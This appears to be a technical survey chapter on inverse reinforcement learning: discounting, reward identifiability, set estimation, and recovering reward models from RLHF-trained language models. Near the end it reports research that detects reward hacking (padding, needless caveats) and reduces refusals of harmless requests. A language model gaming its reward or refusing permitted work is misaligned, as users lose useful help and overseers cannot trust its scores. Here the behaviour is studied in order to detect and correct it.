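All the models so far multiply the value of a reward by the same factor for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In its simplest form, a reward r after a delay of t steps is worth r/(1 + kt), where a larger k means less patience.

A hyperbolic discounter can reverse its preference just because time passes. With k = 1, a reward of 5 now is worth more than a reward of 8 on the next step, which is worth 4. Ten steps earlier, the same rewards are worth 0.45 and 0.67, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. An exponential discounter never reverses its preference in this way, because each step that passes multiplies both values by the same amount.

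An observer who assumes exponential discounting has to treat one of the two choices as a mistake or invent a reward that explains the difference. Using the correct model avoids this problem, and in 2016 Evans and colleagues developed an approach for agents that discount approximately hyperbolically. But even an observer who predicts both choices correctly needs a normative assumption, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, to decide whether a machine acting for this person should take the 5 or wait for the 8.

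The discount factor can be hard to identify even when discounting is exponential. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 proof by Abbring and Daljord that behaviour can reveal it if the demonstrator has rational expectations and the reward meets certain restrictions. They also cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the reward and the discount factor.

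Hyperbolic discounting also changes what behaviour can reveal about the reward. The terms in potential shaping cancel only if the discount is the same at every step. With k = 1, the discount from one step to the next is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, so no single γ makes all the terms cancel. The theorem about slightly wrong discount factors relies on this cancellation, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic agents.

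## Using a reward that is only partly known

An observer who cannot fully determine the reward can often use it anyway, because the missing information matters only for some uses. The shaped two-room reward (0, 9, 0, −9) misrepresents what the agent wants, but someone who plans with it in the original rooms does as well as someone who plans with the true reward.

### A test for each use

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a formal test. They treat the data as a function f of the reward, such as the function that gives each reward's soft-optimal policy. With unlimited data the observer learns f(R) for the true reward R, but cannot distinguish R from any R′ that gives the same data. The use is a second function g, such as the best policy in some environment. A use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if, for all rewards,

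f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R)

In other words, every compatible reward must give the same answer.

Behaviour reveals enough about the reward to choose the best actions in the original environment, whether the demonstrator was perfectly optimal or soft-optimal. It reveals enough to rank all policies there only if the demonstrator was soft-optimal. A perfect optimiser's behaviour is compatible with both the rewards (0, 0, 1, 1) and (−0.9, 0, 0, −2.2), which give different rankings of always switching and always staying. Neither kind of behaviour reveals enough to choose the best actions under new dynamics. Neither reveals enough to determine what the agent wants, which is the use that Skalse and Abate mainly have in mind.

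If an object doesn't determine some part of the reward, nothing computed from that object alone can determine it either. For example, the Q-function doesn't determine how the reward depends on the state an action leads to, so neither does any policy computed from the Q-function. This includes the policies in all three standard models of the demonstrator.

### What comparisons reveal

Instead of watching behaviour, the observer can ask a person which of two trajectories is better. A common model of the answers is that the person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 with probability

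exp(βG₁)/(exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the discounted returns and β measures how reliable the person is. The logarithm of the odds is β(G₁ − G₂), so the frequency of each answer reveals the size of the difference as well as its sign.

Noiseless comparisons give only the order of the outcomes, which may not be enough to choose an action. Suppose a one-step task has three outcomes, worth 0, 0.4 and 1. The agent can take the middle outcome for certain or toss a fair coin between the other two. The coin toss is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the middle outcome were worth 0.6, the agent should refuse. The order is the same in both cases, so noiseless comparisons can't distinguish them. Noisy comparisons can, because with β = 1 the person chooses the best outcome over the middle one 65 per cent of the time in the first case and 60 per cent in the second.

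The observer needs to ask each question many times and get independent answers, which is difficult when the person remembers their previous answer. Asking about gambles instead doesn't require noisy answers. A person who prefers the middle outcome to a 35 per cent chance of the best one, but not to a 45 per cent chance, values it at between 0.35 and 0.45 on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete set of preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories determines the reward up to a positive scale factor, some potential shaping, and the rewards of transitions that cannot be reached.

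What the observer can learn also depends on which trajectories the person compares. If the person compares only whole trajectories, the observer cannot detect shaping whose potential is the same in every starting state. In the two rooms, if every trajectory starts in A, each has the same return under the true reward (0, 0, 1, 1) as under the shaped reward (0, 9, 0, −9). If trajectories can start in either room, the person can compare staying in B forever with staying in A forever. Under the true reward, the returns are 10 and 0, but under the shaped reward both are 0. The person's answers therefore rule out the shaped reward, and only a constant remains unknown.

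Comparing fragments of any length, including single steps and doing nothing, also removes the ambiguity about a constant added to the reward at every step. If all the fragments have the same length, the constant changes both returns equally, so it can't be identified from the comparisons.

The table shows which uses each kind of data supports, assuming unlimited data, a known noise level and an environment where every state is reachable. "Familiar transitions" are those that were already possible in the original environment. The last two columns follow from theorems by Skalse and colleagues about what each kind of data cannot determine about the reward.

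| Data | Best policy, same environment | Ranking policies, same environment | New probabilities for familiar transitions | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal behaviour | Yes | No | No | No |
| Soft-optimal behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Noiseless comparisons | Only if outcomes are certain | No | No | No |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
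| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The comparisons in the fourth row have an advantage over behaviour because the person sees how each trajectory turned out. Watching a policy can't distinguish the true reward from one that adds 2,000 when the door opens and subtracts 8,000 when it sticks, but comparing trajectories with different outcomes would reveal the difference. None of these sources covers transitions that never happen in the original environment, such as pressing "stay" in A and arriving in B. To learn the rewards for those transitions, the observer would have to ask about imaginary events.

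Combining two sources helps when each rules out some rewards that the other allows. Suppose the observer knows the soft-optimal policy in the two rooms and also asks the person, with β = 1, to compare one step of staying in B with one step of staying in A. The person picks B 73 per cent of the time under the true reward and 50 per cent under the shaped reward. This comparison gives no information about the reward for switching, and the policy alone does not determine the potential, but together they determine the reward up to a constant. By contrast, adding the policy to noisy comparisons of whole trajectories gives no new information if every state can be reached, because the comparisons already determine the policy. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources in a single environment are ambiguous in similar ways, so they expect data from several environments to help more.

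### Estimating the whole set

When several rewards fit the data, the observer can keep all of them and postpone the choice. The observer then has to estimate the set of compatible rewards from finite data, and needs a way to measure how wrong the estimate is.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses the Hausdorff distance to compare the estimated set of rewards with the true set of compatible rewards. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. If it is at most ε, every compatible reward is within ε of an estimated one, and every estimated reward is within ε of a compatible one.

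They study perfect optimisers in tasks with a fixed number of steps H, with rewards between −1 and 1. The learner can ask for a sample of the next state, and of the demonstrator's action, in any state it likes. With S states, A actions and an allowed failure probability of δ, they prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of samples of order

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

The power of H falls to 2 if the transition law stays the same throughout the task. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so choosing samples more cleverly helps little in the worst case.

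The constants leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, 20 steps and the same transition law at every step, the lower bound for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 is about 700,000 samples, and the upper bound for uniform sampling is about 155 billion.

Restricting the form of the reward can make it identifiable, but it can also make the set of compatible rewards very sensitive to small errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Suppose one action leads to a green room with probability 0.51 and another does so with probability 0.5, and both otherwise lead to a red room. The demonstrator takes the first action. If the reward depends only on the room, green must be at least as good as red. An observer who estimates the 0.51 as 0.49 would conclude that red is at least as good as green. If the true rewards are 1 for green and −1 for red, the nearest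 reward function in the observer's set assigns 0 to both rooms, which is off by 1 in each. It would still be off by 1 if the true probability were 0.5001 and the estimate 0.4999.

If the reward can also depend on the action, a bonus of 0.02 for the first action repairs the mismatch. Metelli and colleagues prove that in this unrestricted case, a small error in the transition law causes only a small error in the set. They give counterexamples like the one above for state-only rewards, for rewards that stay the same over time, and for rewards that make every wrong action worse by at least a set margin.

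Few observers can question the demonstrator in every state. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) describes work on fixed datasets that replaces the compatible set with a subset and a superset of it. For the agent that never leaves B, with rewards attached to rooms, the subset contains only constant rewards, as before. The superset contains every reward that the recording does not rule out, and B is at least as good as A under all of them.

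Adding demonstrators who are known to be slightly worse than optimal can shrink the set of rewards compatible with the observed behaviour, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* proves that estimating this smaller set is statistically harder.

### Choosing a policy when several rewards remain

A Bayesian observer keeps a posterior, the probability of each reward after seeing the data. Demonstrations never change the relative odds of compatible rewards, so the prior alone determines those odds.

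For example, the rewards (0, 1, 0.9) and (0.3, 1, 0) for rooms (A, B, C) both perfectly explain the three-room agent that always goes to B. The observer's prior gives the first a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8. Now someone locks B, and the observer must choose a room where the agent will stay permanently, with γ = 0.9. Staying in C is worth 9 under the first reward and 0 under the second, while staying in A is worth 0 under the first and 3 under the second.

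| Choice | Regret under (0, 1, 0.9) | Regret under (0.3, 1, 0) | Average regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 1.8 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| C with probability 0.75, otherwise A | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

An observer who minimises average regret picks A. One who minimises the worst regret picks at random, with C three times as likely as A. This protects against the loss of 9 but raises the average regret.

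Lazzati and Metelli prove that minimising average regret is the same as planning with the average reward. A policy's return is linear in the reward, and the best return under each reward does not depend on the policy chosen, so only the average reward affects the choice. In the example, the average reward is 0.24 for A and 0.18 for C, which again favours A. Any ordinary planning algorithm can therefore minimise average regret. Minimising the worst regret is computationally hard in general, and Lazzati and Metelli consider it potentially too conservative.

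Both criteria depend on the scale of the rewards, which a perfect optimiser's behaviour does not reveal. Multiplying the first reward by 100 does not change the behaviour it explains, but it raises C's average reward from 0.18 to 18 and reverses the average-regret choice. If the second reward is multiplied by 100 instead, the worst-regret rule picks A 97 per cent of the time. Without a limit on the size of the rewards, the worst regret is infinite. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the usual limits, −1 and 1, introduce a bias that nobody has worked out.

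Averaging can also hide the ambiguity it is meant to handle. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, Lazzati and Metelli use a prior that treats positive and negative value functions symmetrically. The unknown values cancel in the average, leaving log π(a|s) after rescaling. This is the myopic reward, which keeps an agent in A once the effects of the actions there are swapped. The average is a sensible summary only if the prior is sensible, and treating policies neutrally does not make a prior neutral about what people want.

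A reward that someone wrote down can also be uncertain. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a hand-written reward as evidence about the designer's true aims rather than a complete statement of them. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. A candidate for the true reward is therefore more probable if it gives a high score to the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment.

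Suppose a designer thinking only of rooms A and B writes a reward of 1 for B and 0 for everything else. The agent then finds a shortcut to B through a room C that the designer never considered. Taken literally, the reward makes C harmless. Inverse reward design treats the 0 for C as uninformative, because any other number would have produced the same behaviour in A and B, so the agent remains as uncertain about C as it was before. An agent that plans for the worst plausible reward therefore takes the longer route, but it also avoids every other unfamiliar room, including the good ones.

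### Recovering the objectives of language models

Language models offer an unusual chance to test these methods, because researchers can know the reward that shaped the behaviour. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model to people's comparisons between responses, then train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If training reaches the optimum, the trained model π_E and the starting model π₀ are related by

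π_E(response) ∝ π₀(response) × exp(R(response)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms, R equals β log(π_E/π₀) plus a number that depends only on the prompt.

This is the soft-optimal rule with one large simplification: each response counts as a single action that ends the task, so there is no next state and no value function to confuse with the reward. The reward is therefore determined except for one constant per prompt, which cannot change the ranking of responses to that prompt. The problem is in principle far less ambiguous than in the two rooms, but in practice researchers have limited samples, overlapping features, and no data on responses that neither model ever produces. Training may also stop short of the optimum.

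In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. They then looked for a reward that scored the trained model's responses above the starting model's by a margin. The recovered rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or not with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy. Retraining the smaller model on its recovered reward cut the rate of toxic continuations from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, slightly below the 6.7 per cent achieved with the original reward. For the larger model, neither reward made much difference.

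Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well but assigned very different scores, some mainly penalising toxicity and others mainly rewarding its absence. The researchers call this variety a strength because it reflects the range of human preferences and lets a developer choose. That interpretation is doubtful because the rewards come from successive stages of one training run on one model, so their differences reflect the optimiser's path and are not evidence of differences between people.

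In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) measure the ambiguity in the reward. They assume that the reward for each response is a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model. They start from a prior centred on zero and update a probability distribution over the weights in five rounds, each with new pairs of responses from the trained and starting models. They then check whether the remaining uncertainty can be used to flag unfamiliar inputs, and whether the average reward works as a training signal.

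On the toxicity task, the recovered reward picked out the trained model's response in 75 per cent of pairs for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 77 per cent for one with eight billion. On a helpfulness task, the figure was about 73 per cent for both. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward identified the affected outputs with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average reward scored 0.63 to 0.70, and an ordinary toxicity classifier did little better than guessing.

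Because the first round's data left the reward under-determined, a model retrained on that reward learned to avoid toxicity by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Later rounds added data, and models trained on the resulting rewards wrote fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained on the true reward.

Bou and colleagues' evidence that the ambiguity itself disappeared is weaker. They compared five rounds with a single round and found that the distribution over weights became much narrower (its log-volume measure fell from −196 to −897), while accuracy on pairs stayed at about 75 per cent. With exact Bayesian updating, splitting the same data into rounds would not change the final distribution, so the narrowing must come from extra data or from their approximation, which treats the weights as independent.

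The independent approximation is least reliable where the reward is ambiguous. Suppose two features always take the same value, so the data can determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data fix the sum to within about 0.1, the correct variance of each weight is still about 0.5. The approximation gives 0.01, which makes both weights look well determined even though the data cannot separate them.

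*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible reward, a neural network that takes the whole response as input. For each prompt, the network receives one response from the trained model and four from the starting model, and learns to identify the trained model's. If the relation between the two models holds, it does this best by scoring responses by their true reward. With only one response from the starting model, the formula reduces to the one that Bou and colleagues use.

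The method was tested on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs. New models trained on the recovered rewards performed almost as well as the originals, winning 46 to 49 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. A method that copies the trained model's preferences without a separate reward did slightly better, so recovering the reward is worthwhile only if it has other uses.

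Beigi and colleagues look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They break the recovered reward into a sum of simpler features and flag those that add unusually large amounts to the reward in known examples of hacking, such as padding and needless caveats. Penalising the flagged features and retraining cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so it is poorly suited to finding kinds that nobody has anticipated.

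They acknowledge that many rewards fit the same behaviour, but argue that their reward only needs to explain the change in behaviour and support interventions on its features. These two uses have different requirements under the test of Skalse and colleagues. Retraining a similar model only requires the right differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Identifying which feature drives the score requires more, because two rewards can give every observed response the same score while weighting padding and, say, thoroughness differently. The successful interventions provide direct evidence that the flagged features matter in these models, which a close fit alone would not.

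Two other studies try to narrow the set of possible rewards instead of accepting it as it is. *Learning from Failures* (2025) gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward misjudges or barely separates, on the grounds that these constrain the reward most. Kim and colleagues state limits on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, rather than assuming an optimal demonstrator. They apply this method to language models as well as gridworlds.

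Methods that compare a trained model with its starting point recover only what the training changed. If the starting model already avoided insults and further training did not change this, the ratio π_E/π₀ is the same for polite and insulting responses, so the recovered reward scores them equally. An auditor who took that reward as the model's whole objective would wrongly conclude that the objective does not penalize insults.
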